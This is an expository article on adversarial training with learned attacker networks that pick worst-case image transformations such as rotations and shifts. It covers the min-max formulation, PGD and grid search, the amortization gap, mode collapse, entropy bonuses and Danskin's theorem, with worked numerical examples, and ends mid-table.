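# Learned attackers that choose worst-case transformations for adversarial training

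## Training on worst-case transformations, and replacing the search with a network

Adversarial training is a way of making a neural network more reliable. The developer alters each training example in whatever permitted way currently causes the largest error, and trains the network on the altered version. The method grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person barely notices, but which a network misclassifies. Most of that research changed individual pixel values, but ordinary transformations such as rotations, shifts and colour changes also cause failures. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary classifier's accuracy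 fell from 93% to 3% when they searched for a damaging combination of rotation and shift for each picture.

Finding such a combination takes many trials, and adversarial training has to repeat the search every time it uses an example. A learned attacker is a second network that outputs damaging transformations in one or a few forward passes. It trains alongside the target network, the model meant to become robust.

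### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem nested inside another. For transformations the formula becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi} L\big(\theta,\,T(x;\phi),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is an example, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the weights of the target network. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. $T(x;\phi)$ is the example after a transformation, and the transformation parameters $\phi$ are the numbers or choices that specify it: an angle, a magnitude, a type of operation. $\Phi$ is the set of values that the developer allows. In the original version, $x+\delta$ stands in place of $T(x;\phi)$, with $\delta$ a small change to the pixels.

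If rotation is the only transformation, $\phi$ is a single angle, and $\Phi$ might run from −30 to +30 degrees. The inner maximization finds the angle at which the loss on a given picture is highest, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss at those angles. In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of pictures, the training program searches for an angle that gives a high loss on each picture, then updates the weights once on the rotated batch.

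If the loss stays low even at the maximum, no allowed transformation makes the network misclassify the input. This guarantee holds only if the inner maximization finds the maximum, and it covers only the transformations in $\Phi$, which has to exclude any that change the right answer. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so training on it with the label "6" teaches the network to classify 9s as 6s.

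The usual way to attack the inner problem is per-example search, and the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a rotation, PGD starts at a random angle, computes how the loss changes as the angle changes, and moves the angle a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leads outside the allowed range, PGD brings the angle back to the nearest allowed value:

$$\phi_{t+1}=\Pi_{\Phi}\big(\phi_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial L/\partial\phi)\big)$$

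Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\Phi$ is the projection back into the allowed set. PGD works well for pixel changes because it hardly matters which peak of the loss it reaches. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the runs ended at many peaks that were far apart but nearly the same height.

### Why the search is hard for transformations

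Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and shift. They found many low local peaks and, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, large flat regions where the gradient gives almost no direction. A classifier can also get a picture wrong at one angle, right at a slightly larger one, and wrong again further on.

They compared three searches on classifiers with standard training. The grid tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

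| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Trying ten random transformations did far more damage than taking 200 gradient steps. The experiments in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most damaging rotations and shifts. A grid is practical for these because they have only three parameters, but each additional parameter would multiply the number of grid points to test.

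Other transformations have no usable gradient. Posterizing an image reduces the number of distinct colour levels, and solarizing it inverts the pixels brighter than some threshold. *FreeAugment* (2024) lists both as operations that are not differentiable in their magnitude, and uses a straight-through estimate, which sets the missing derivative to 1. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019) points out that earlier search methods relied on image libraries that do not pass gradients through their operations, so it uses rewritten, differentiable versions. Even when the operations are differentiable, the choice between them, say between a rotation and a contrast change, is discrete.

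Discrete choices also multiply quickly. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) uses 211 combinations of operation and strength. Three operations in a row give about 9 million sequences, and five give about 400 billion. Volpi and Murino treated the target network as a black box and searched with random sampling and with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best sequences found so far. With 1,000 evaluations, the genetic algorithm found a sequence that cut accuracy on MNIST from 99.3% to 12.2%. However, they searched for the single sequence that does the most harm when applied to every image in the dataset. The inner maximization in the formula above requires a separate search for each image, since each may have a different worst case.

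Even an effective search must be repeated throughout training, because every update to the target network changes its weaknesses. The worst angle for a picture in the last epoch (one pass through the training data) may now be harmless. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that grid search inside the training loop could easily multiply training time by 100 or 1,000. They instead used the worst of ten random transformations, which multiplied it by about six.

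### A network in place of the search

The searches for different pictures have a lot in common, and a network can learn what they share. The general name for this idea is amortization. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes it as spreading the computational cost of optimization over many similar problems: a model learns to predict the solutions, and each new problem then needs only a prediction. In adversarial training, the learned attacker $A_\psi$ with weights $\psi$ replaces the separate maximization for each example with one maximization over its own weights:

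$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,T(x;A_\psi),\,y\big)\Big]$$

A network can replace the search only if worst cases follow some pattern. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example from control, in which a controller must swing a pendulum whose mass is uncertain. Heavy pendulums are more likely to cause failure when the controller applies large torques, and a network can learn this pattern instead of solving for the worst case again in every state.

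The first networks of this kind in image classification changed pixels. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained feed-forward networks to turn an image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The training objective balanced closeness to the original image against success in changing the classifier's output. They also suggested using the adversarial images in adversarial training, and replacing any attacker that stopped succeeding with a newly trained one.

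Amos reports a case from generative modelling in which a learned predictor was 25,000 times faster than solving the same problems from scratch. Amortization saves much less time in adversarial training, because the target network still needs its own updates and the attacker must also keep updating as the problem it has learned to solve changes. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) timed one epoch on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Ordinary training took 107 seconds, training with PGD took 1,355 seconds, and training with a learned attacker took between 310 and 825 seconds, depending on the design. Their middle design, at 623 seconds, took about six times as long as ordinary training. Worst-of-10 search had roughly the same overhead in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, although the two groups used different networks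 and attacks. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a learned attacker to a handful of random guesses, and the attacker would also have to find better transformations.

### What the attacker receives as input

Some learned attackers receive no information about the individual example. They output a single augmentation policy, which is a rule or probability distribution over transformations, and the training program applies it to all the data. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a policy network of this type. In the rotation example, the network could learn that large clockwise angles do more harm on average than small ones, but it could assign a clockwise turn to one picture and an anticlockwise turn to another only by chance.

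An attacker that receives each example as input can adapt its transformations to that example. In *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticize uniform policies for ignoring differences between images, and train a policy network that chooses operations and magnitudes for each photograph. They freeze the detector (their target network) while the policy network trains, then freeze the policy network while the detector trains. Only the detector is used in the field, so the attacker adds no computation there.

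The image alone, however, contains no information about the target network's current weaknesses, so an attacker that receives only the image has to store that information in its weights and keep it up to date. The attacker gets more information if it also receives the gradient of the target network's loss on the image, which takes one extra backward pass per example. Jiang and colleagues built attackers with and without this gradient, though theirs output pixel changes rather than transformation parameters. On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack, the target network classified 0.01% of test images correctly after training against the attacker that received only the image, and 51% after training against the one that also received the gradient. They also built an attacker that applies the same network twice, with a new gradient computed in between, to imitate two steps of PGD. Amos calls models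 that use the objective in this way semi-amortized, and models that don't fully amortized.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to rotations. The gradient with respect to pixels is an excellent guide to harmful pixel changes, but in the experiments above the gradient with respect to the angle was a poor guide to harmful rotations. A network could in principle learn when to ignore the angle gradient.

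### Two ways to train the attacker

If the transformation is differentiable, the attacker can learn by backpropagation. For a rotation, this means multiplying the derivatives of the loss with respect to the rotated picture, the rotated picture with respect to the angle, and the angle with respect to the attacker's weights. The product gives the direction in which to change the weights to increase the loss.

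Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, trained a rotating attacker in this way against an object detector. They used a spatial transformer, a network component that rotates or shifts its input through differentiable operations, and applied it to the detector's internal feature maps instead of the image. They had to limit the rotation to 10 degrees in either direction because the attacker could otherwise easily turn objects upside down, which is usually the hardest position to recognize.

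Backpropagation stops at any operation without a derivative. REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, avoids the problem because it never differentiates the transformation or the target network. The attacker outputs probabilities, the training program draws a transformation at random from them, and the target network's loss serves as the reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the update, which in the notation used here is

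$$\Delta\psi=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\psi\log p_\psi(\phi)$$

with $r$ the reward, $b$ a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and $p_\psi(\phi)$ the probability that the attacker gave to the transformation drawn. Suppose the recent average loss is 1.5. If a draw of +20 degrees produces a loss of 2.5, the update makes +20 degrees more probable. If a draw of −5 degrees produces 0.4, the update makes −5 degrees less probable. Williams proved that, on average, such updates never point against the gradient of the expected reward, and that they follow it exactly when all weights share one learning rate.

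Individual updates are noisy because each relies on a few randomly drawn transformations and gives no direct information about the others. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging each policy's loss over an epoch and normalizing it across the policies tried in parallel. Attackers within one system can also be trained by different methods. Wang and colleagues' second attacker hid parts of an object behind a mask of zeros and ones. Gradients could not pass through the step that drew the mask, so they borrowed from REINFORCE, keeping the masks that most reduced the detector's score and training the attacker to reproduce them.

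### Strength, coverage and benefit to training

Whether a learned attacker "works" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The amortization gap is how far the network's loss falls short of the highest loss possible for each example. Measuring it requires a search that gets close to that maximum, and PGD does not do so for rotations, as the table above shows. A high loss also means little if the transformation has made the object unrecognizable.

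A learned attacker may expose only a few of a model's weaknesses. One that rotates every picture by +28 degrees might reach a high loss on most of them and never expose a failure at −20 degrees. Concentrating on a few outputs when other damaging ones exist is called mode collapse. Baluja and Fischer saw something close to it in one of their architectures, which added nearly the same ghostly piece of a football to every image, although other architectures produced varied changes.

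The target network's improvement is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test examples that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. That attack should differ from the one used in training. Higher robust accuracy does not prove that the training attacker found the worst cases, because training against a weak attacker can also improve the network. Worst-of-10 search misses many failures that a grid search finds, yet when Engstrom and colleagues trained on the transformations it selected, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full grid search reached 69%, compared with 59% after training on random rotations and shifts.

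## What theory predicts about the gap and about collapse

Suppose a developer allows only three rotations and has two training images. Under the current target network, the losses are:

| Rotation | Image A | Image B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +30° | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Per-example search picks −30 degrees for image A and +30 degrees for image B, and reaches an average loss of 3.5. An attacker that must treat both images alike does best with −30 degrees, which averages 2.5. This is 1 below the maximum because image B's loss is 1 instead of 3. Randomizing does not help, since an even mix of −30 and +30 degrees averages 2.25 and uniform random rotations average about 1.67.

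The amortization gap is this shortfall, averaged over the data. Writing $\ell(\phi)$ for $L(\theta,T(x;\phi),y)$, the loss on one example after transformation $\phi$, the gap of an attacker with weights $\psi$ is

$$G(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ell(\phi)-\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim A_\psi}\,\ell(\phi)\Big]$$

The inner expectation matters only for attackers that draw their transformations at random.

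### Where the term comes from

Amos traces the word "amortization" in this sense to variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions that are hard to compute exactly. One of its main applications is the variational autoencoder, a generative model that explains each image by a small set of hidden variables. Training it requires estimating which hidden values are likely for each image. Older methods optimized that estimate separately for each image. The autoencoder instead uses an encoder network, which outputs the estimate in one pass, just as a learned attacker outputs a transformation.

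In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured how much error this shortcut adds. They trained autoencoders, then optimized the estimate individually for up to 1,000 training images and compared the results with the encoder's output. They called the difference the amortization gap. On MNIST it was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability) out of a total error of 2.77. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was 4.22 out of 7.28, and on a simplified version of CIFAR-10 it was 37.47 out of 52.22. The gap's share of the error grew from about half to over 70% as the images became harder to model. The rest of the error came from the form of the estimate, since even the best Gaussian, for example, may not match the true distribution.

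These numbers do not carry over to attackers, but the method of comparing the network with individual searches does.

### Missing information, limited capacity and lag

An attacker can fall short because its input lacks information, because its architecture cannot represent the best answer, or because its training has not caught up with the target network. To separate these causes, compare four average losses:

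- $V_{\text{best}}$, which per-example search reaches if it always finds the maximum
- $V_{\text{input}}$, the highest that any rule could reach using only the attacker's input
- $V_{\text{arch}}$, the highest that the attacker's architecture could reach with ideal weights
- $V_{\text{now}}$, which the attacker reaches with its current weights

Each one maximizes over a narrower set of options than the one before, so none of the three differences below can be negative:

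$$G=(V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{input}})+(V_{\text{input}}-V_{\text{arch}})+(V_{\text{arch}}-V_{\text{now}})$$

An attacker that receives no input and still draws all three rotations with equal probability has a gap of 3.5 − 1.67 = 1.83 in the example. Missing information accounts for 1 of this, because no shared rotation averages more than 2.5. Capacity accounts for none of it, because the attacker's architecture can represent "always −30 degrees". The remaining 0.83 comes from incomplete training.

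More training or a larger network cannot remove the part of the gap due to missing information. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) proved the corresponding result for variational inference and called the shortfall the conditioning gap. If a network's input omits something relevant, all the cases that differ only in the omitted part must share one answer. In the paper's setting, the best shared answer can lie between the correct ones and resemble none of them. An attacker that maximizes average loss can end up in a similar position. If one image has losses 4, 3 and 0 at the three rotations and another has 0, 3 and 4, the best shared choice is the middle one, no rotation, which is the worst case for neither image. The conditioning gap disappears when the omitted information does not affect the answer.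 For example, if the strongest permitted blur were the worst case for every image, an attacker without any input would lose nothing.

It is less clear what an attacker lacks when it receives the image but no gradient. At any moment the target network's weights are fixed, so each labelled image has a definite worst-case loss, and a flexible enough attacker could in principle memorize a transformation that reaches it. Jiang and colleagues report that their attacker's training was severely unstable without the gradient. The resulting near-zero robust accuracy therefore does not show that the image alone contains too little information, because the attacker may have failed to learn or to keep up with the target network.

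A small attacker network may be unable to represent a complicated relation between images and their worst-case transformations. Cremer and colleagues found that larger encoders reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, but most of the gap remained. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible encoder fits the training set too closely, and that restricting it can improve results on new data. This concern is weaker for an attacker that only transforms training images, although its choices still affect what the target network learns.

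The other capacity problem is continuity. Suppose the worst rotation is −30 degrees for one photograph and +30 degrees for a slightly different one. A network that outputs a single angle, varying continuously with the image, must output 0 degrees for some image between the two, and the loss may be lowest at that angle. An attacker that outputs probabilities for separate options can avoid this by shifting probability directly from −30 to +30 degrees.

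The training objective can produce the same error. Amos distinguishes regression, in which a network learns to reproduce solutions from an earlier search, from objective-based learning, in which it directly improves the quantity of interest. Regression has trouble when a problem has several solutions. If −30 and +30 degrees are equally harmful and the search returns each half of the time, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0 degrees. Objective-based learning avoids this problem, but it can settle on a local peak. Amos suggests that it probably works best where gradient steps could solve each problem from scratch, which they often fail to do for rotations. He also allows that a network may succeed where individual gradient searches fail, because it draws on what it has learned from other examples.

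Lag arises because the attacker and the target network train together. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) documents the same problem in autoencoders. Early in training, the encoder's estimates fell far behind the changing model, which pushed the model towards a poor solution that ignored its hidden variables. The remedy was to update the encoder more often. An attacker can likewise take several training steps for each step of the target network, but each extra step adds training time. Jiang and colleagues borrowed a faster technique from generative adversarial networks and gave the two networks different learning rates.

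### Why an attacker should concentrate

Consider an attacker that outputs a probability $p(\phi)$ for each transformation and receives no reward except the loss. Since an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it,

$$\sum_{\phi}p(\phi)\,\ell(\phi)\;\le\;\max_{\phi}\ell(\phi)$$

The two sides are equal only if all the probability lies on maximizers. For image A, the optimal attacker outputs −30 degrees every time. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) uses this inequality to explain why a distribution over pixel changes collapses to a single point unless something in the objective prevents it. If several transformations tie for the maximum, any division of probability among them is equally good, so the attacker still has no incentive to cover them all.

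An attack should therefore concentrate on the true maximum, and the amortization gap on image A is zero. Coverage is poor, however, because the target network never trains on image A at +30 degrees, where its loss is also higher than on the upright image. Continued training may partly fix this. Once the target network's loss at −30 degrees has fallen below 1, +30 degrees becomes the new worst case, and an attacker that keeps up will switch to it. Coverage would then grow over time, provided the loss at −30 degrees stays low after the switch.

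An attacker that concentrates on a lower peak fails on both counts. If it always turns image A by +30 degrees, it reaches a loss of 1 instead of 4 and never applies the most damaging rotation. Training by backpropagation can leave an attacker stuck there. The loss is 1 at +30 degrees and 0.5 at 0 degrees. If it falls steadily between those angles, the gradient there keeps pushing the angle back towards +30 degrees and provides no information about the higher peak on the other side.

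Random draws offer a way out, but it narrows as the attacker concentrates. Suppose the attacker has one adjustable score per rotation and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The average REINFORCE update to a rotation's score is then proportional to

$$p(\phi)\,\big(\ell(\phi)-\bar{\ell}\,\big)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the attacker's current expected loss. With equal probabilities on image A, $\bar\ell$ is 1.83 and the update for −30 degrees is 0.72. If the attacker has already put 98% of its probability on +30 degrees and 1% on each alternative, the update is 0.03, about 24 times smaller. It also depends on a draw that occurs once in a hundred tries. The average update still points the right way, but the target network may change substantially before the attacker responds.

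The attacker's outputs look equally narrow whether it has correctly concentrated on a few transformations or has failed. To tell which has happened, an experimenter has to compare the attacker's loss with the losses of alternative transformations.

### What an entropy bonus changes

The usual way to keep an attacker from concentrating is an entropy bonus. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_\phi p(\phi)\log p(\phi)$, is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. The attacker now maximizes

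$$\sum_\phi p(\phi)\,\ell(\phi)+\lambda H(p)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much spread is worth relative to loss. To find the optimum, add a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

$$\ell(\phi)-\lambda\big(\log p(\phi)+1\big)-\mu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^*(\phi)=\frac{e^{\ell(\phi)/\lambda}}{\sum_{\phi'}e^{\ell(\phi')/\lambda}}$$

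For image A with $\lambda=1$, the three exponentials are 54.60, 1.65 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 58.97, gives probabilities of about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.05, and the expected loss is about 3.76. Other values of $\lambda$ give a different balance:

| $\lambda$ | −30° | 0° | +30° | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 3.76 |
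| 3 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 2.69 |
| very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.83 |

The entropy bonus thus creates a gap even when the attacker has perfect information, unlimited capacity and no lag. The optimal distribution must score at least as well as a point mass on the maximum, which has zero entropy, and entropy over $n$ options cannot exceed $\log n$. The expected loss is therefore at least $\max\ell-\lambda\log n$, so the gap is at most $\lambda\log n$. With three rotations and $\lambda=1$, the lower bound on the loss is 2.90, well below the 3.76 that the attacker reaches.

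One practical difficulty is that the formula depends on the scale of the losses. If training reduces all of image A's losses to a tenth while $\lambda$ stays at 1, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.29 and 0.30. The attacker then chooses almost uniformly at random, much like random augmentation, although the relative harm of the three rotations has not changed. To keep the attacker selective, a developer would have to lower $\lambda$ as the losses fall, or rescale the losses.

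Entropy also rewards spreading probability over harmless options as much as over damaging ones, so high entropy is weak evidence of useful coverage. Suppose the developer replaces the harmless rotation in the example with 100 harmless options, each with a loss of 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the attacker then puts about 74% of its probability on the harmless options combined and 25% on −30 degrees.

The derivation also assumes that the attacker can output any distribution. An attacker limited to a bell curve over angles can increase its entropy by widening the curve around −30 degrees, but it cannot put separate peaks at −30 and +30 degrees.

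### What an inexact attacker does to training

Lowering the loss on the attacker's chosen transformation does not necessarily lower the worst-case loss, since the worst transformation may change along with the weights. The usual justification for training this way is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. Let $F(\theta)=\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ell(\theta,\phi)$ be the worst-case loss on an example. The theorem requires that $\Phi$ be compact (for a set of numbers, this means bounded and including its endpoints) and that the loss and its gradient with respect to the weights be continuous. The rate at which $F$ changes as the weights move in direction $v$ is then

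$$F'(\theta;v)=\max_{\phi\in\Phi^*(\theta)}v\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\phi)$$

where $\Phi^*(\theta)$ contains every transformation that attains the maximum. If there is only one, the gradient of the worst-case loss is simply the gradient of the ordinary loss at that transformation, and a small enough step against it makes progress.

A finite list of image operations is compact, as the theorem requires. The theorem needs derivatives only with respect to the network's weights, so non-differentiable operations such as posterizing and solarizing are allowed. If an attacker outputs continuous distributions, the set of possible distributions may not be compact. Dong and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for that case under extra conditions on the distributions.

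Gradient descent can fail, however, when several maximizers tie. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that the negative gradient at any maximizer, unless it is zero, is a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. But Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the worst-case loss rises at any learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that this happens because the inner problem can have several solutions, and the best direction depends on all of them.

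Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the loss at −30 degrees be $3+w_1+w_2$ and the loss at +30 degrees be $3-2w_1+w_2$. At $w_1=w_2=0$ both equal 3. If the attacker returns only −30 degrees, a step of 0.1 against the gradient sets both weights to −0.1. The loss at −30 degrees falls to 2.8, but the loss at +30 degrees rises to 3.1, which becomes the new worst case. A smaller step still raises the worst case, but by less. Lowering $w_2$ alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 2.9, but finding that direction requires considering both rotations. Exact ties may be rare in practice, but near ties have the same effect at ordinary step sizes. If the loss at +30 degrees had started at 2.95, the same step would have raised the worst case from 3 to 3.05.

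Coverage therefore matters in a way that the amortization gap does not measure. An attacker that returns only one of several equally bad transformations has no gap, yet training against it can move the target network in a harmful direction. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that combines several maximizers, and on CIFAR-10 robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD. PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLU activations and batch normalization, both very common components, and they say current theory cannot explain this. The counterexample thus proves that training with a single maximizer can go wrong, but not that it usually does.

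If the attacker misses the maximum, the theorem offers no guarantee. On image A, an attacker that returns +30 degrees supplies the gradient there, where the loss is 1, and following that gradient may not reduce the loss at −30 degrees, which is 4. Jiang and colleagues note that the two gradients can have a negative inner product, in which case a small step that lowers the loss for one transformation raises it for the other. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also says that substantially suboptimal inner solutions can make the outer update misleading, and adds that developers usually stop the inner search early anyway. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to such training, but reports that the resulting networks have generally been robust to the type of attack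 used in training.

Inexact solutions can also make training cycle without converging. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with the problem $\min_x\max_y xy$, whose solution is $x=y=0$. Each round lowers $x$ by a small multiple of $y$ and raises $y$ by the same multiple of $x$. Starting from $x=1$, $y=0$ with a step size of 0.0001, the pair follows a roughly circular path of radius 1, drifting outwards by about 0.03% per lap, and never approaches the solution. Here $y$ represents the attacker and always lags behind $x$. If $y$ were limited to values from −1 to 1 and took its best value in every round, the worst-case loss would be $|x|$, and $x$ would move steadily towards zero.

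An exact attacker does not guarantee convergence either. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a linear classifier and an attacker take turns playing their best response to each other. It proves that this process may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

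### Can a network represent the ideal attack?

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, asked whether a network could represent the best attack. They studied bounded changes to the input itself and treated the attack as a function from a labelled example to a change. They defined this function by the path of a point that starts at the example and moves continuously in the direction of rising loss while staying within the bound. PGD follows a discrete-step version of this path. Starting points divide into regions according to where their paths lead, and the attack varies smoothly within each region but can jump at the borders.

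The construction assumes that the loss is twice differentiable almost everywhere and has finitely many critical points (peaks, valleys and saddles), none of them flat and all at least as far apart as the largest allowed change. Haldar and Song proved that a ReLU network of fixed depth can approximate any such piecewise smooth function as closely as desired, except on a small set of inputs near the borders. As the network widens, the probability that an input falls in that set shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/d}$, where $m$ is the smaller of the network's width and its number of nonzero weights, and $d$ is the effective dimension of the data. For ten-dimensional data, halving this bound takes about 1,000 times the width. Another theorem gives rates at which the trained classifier and attacker approach their ideal counterparts as the dataset grows, but it assumes that training comes close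 to the best possible weights for both.

These statements about $V_{\text{arch}}$ imply that, with enough width, limited capacity need not leave much of a gap. They have little bearing on lag, and "ideal" may mean only locally optimal, because the conditions checked in the proof identify a local maximum. On image A, moving uphill in loss from +5 degrees could end at +30 degrees, where the loss is 1, and a network that imitated this search perfectly would make the same mistake.

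The experiments covered only four two-dimensional classification problems. Test losses under learned attacks mostly approached those under PGD. The learned attack caused fewer misclassifications than PGD on two of the datasets and a similar number on another.

Rotations and colour changes fit the assumptions poorly. The flat regions that Engstrom and colleagues found on MNIST violate the condition on critical points, and there is no continuous path to follow when choosing between a rotation and a contrast change. Transformations have far fewer parameters than pixel changes, but $d$ does not shrink in proportion because the network still takes the whole image as input to choose them.

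### Refining a prediction with a few search steps

One semi-amortized design predicts a transformation and then improves it with a short search. Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, worked out how much each part contributes in an idealized setting. Their method solves $M$ problems in advance and stores the solutions. For a new problem, it retrieves the solution of the most similar stored problem and refines it with $K$ steps of PGD. They asked how large $M$ must be to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ on every possible problem.

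The answer depends on how fast PGD converges. They assume a convex objective, which has no separate valleys for a minimization to get stuck in. If it is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, each step multiplies the remaining error by at most a factor $\rho<1$. Leaving out constants, the required memory then lies between

$$\Big(\frac{\rho^K}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\Big)^{d}\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(\frac{\rho^K}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{d}$$

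where $d$ is the number of parameters that distinguish one problem from another. In their test on ridge regression, $d$ was 6 and $\rho$ about 0.77. With these values, one extra PGD step cuts both bounds to about a fifth. After roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log(1/\rho)$ steps, or 18 for an error of 0.01, PGD reaches the target without help and stored solutions add nothing.

Predictions help more when the objective is so flat near its optimum that PGD slows down. Pan and colleagues proved that in this case the memory needed for a given speed-up grows only polynomially with the number of steps, whereas their bound for the strongly convex case grows exponentially. Consistent with this, a larger memory barely reduced the number of steps in experiments on ridge regression but reduced it substantially in two flatter variants. They conclude that amortization helps most where online optimization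 requires a lot of computation.

For an attacker, which maximizes, the corresponding assumption is that the loss has a single peak as a function of the transformation parameters. Rotations violate this assumption. Suppose that image A's loss rises steadily from 0 degrees in both directions, reaching 1 at +30 degrees and 4 at −30 degrees. PGD started at +5 degrees then ends at +30 degrees no matter how many steps it takes, while PGD started at −5 degrees ends at −30 degrees. When there are several peaks, the predicted starting point determines which one PGD climbs, and extra steps cannot correct a bad start. A good prediction could therefore remain useful well beyond the point where the convex theory makes it redundant. Pan and colleagues note that their analysis would extend to non-convex problems that have comparable convergence rates, but PGD has no such rate towards the highest peak of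 a loss like image A's.

An attack on CIFAR-10 with rotations and shifts also violates Pan and colleagues' assumption that solutions have many more dimensions than the parameters that distinguish the problems. The solution consists of three numbers, while the image that defines the problem consists of 3,072. If $d$ were anywhere near 3,072, the bounds would require an impossibly large number of stored solutions. A learned attacker can do better only if worst cases depend on a few features that many images share.

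## Attack strength measured against per-example search

The closest comparisons between learned attackers and per-example search come from research on pixel changes. In most of these experiments, both attack the same target network on the same test images and can change each pixel value by at most about 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Some of the findings depend on the attacker changing pixels. PGD is a strong search for pixel changes, so an attacker that matches it is probably close to the worst case. Random search is nearly useless there. Jiang and colleagues tried 100,000 random pixel changes on each test image, and their two robust networks still classified about 83% of the images correctly, only two or three percentage points fewer than without any attack. Engstrom and colleagues found that random search is stronger than PGD for rotations and shifts, so an attacker that merely matched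 PGD on these could still be far from the worst case. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, since rotations and shifts require it to output far fewer numbers.

The way of making the comparison does carry over, and so does the problem of lag.

The results also depend on the strength of the attack used to test the finished network, since a weak attack makes any network look robust. The weakest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. PGD-20 and PGD-100 take 20 and 100 smaller steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) tries to push the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one, instead of raising the usual training loss. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which needs no access to gradients. In a test by Dong and colleagues, a published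 network classified 70.85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD-20 but only 37.45% under an attack on its internal features.

### An attacker that receives the gradient

Jiang and colleagues call their method L2L, for "learning to learn". Their three attackers share one convolutional architecture. Its last layer squashes each output to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by the largest permitted change, so the attacker cannot exceed the limit. One attacker receives only the image, another also receives the loss gradient, and the two-step attacker receives a second gradient as well.

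The table gives the time per training epoch on CIFAR-10 and the accuracy of the trained target networks. The last column shows each network's accuracy under the attacker used in its training.

| Training attacker | Seconds per epoch | No attack | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
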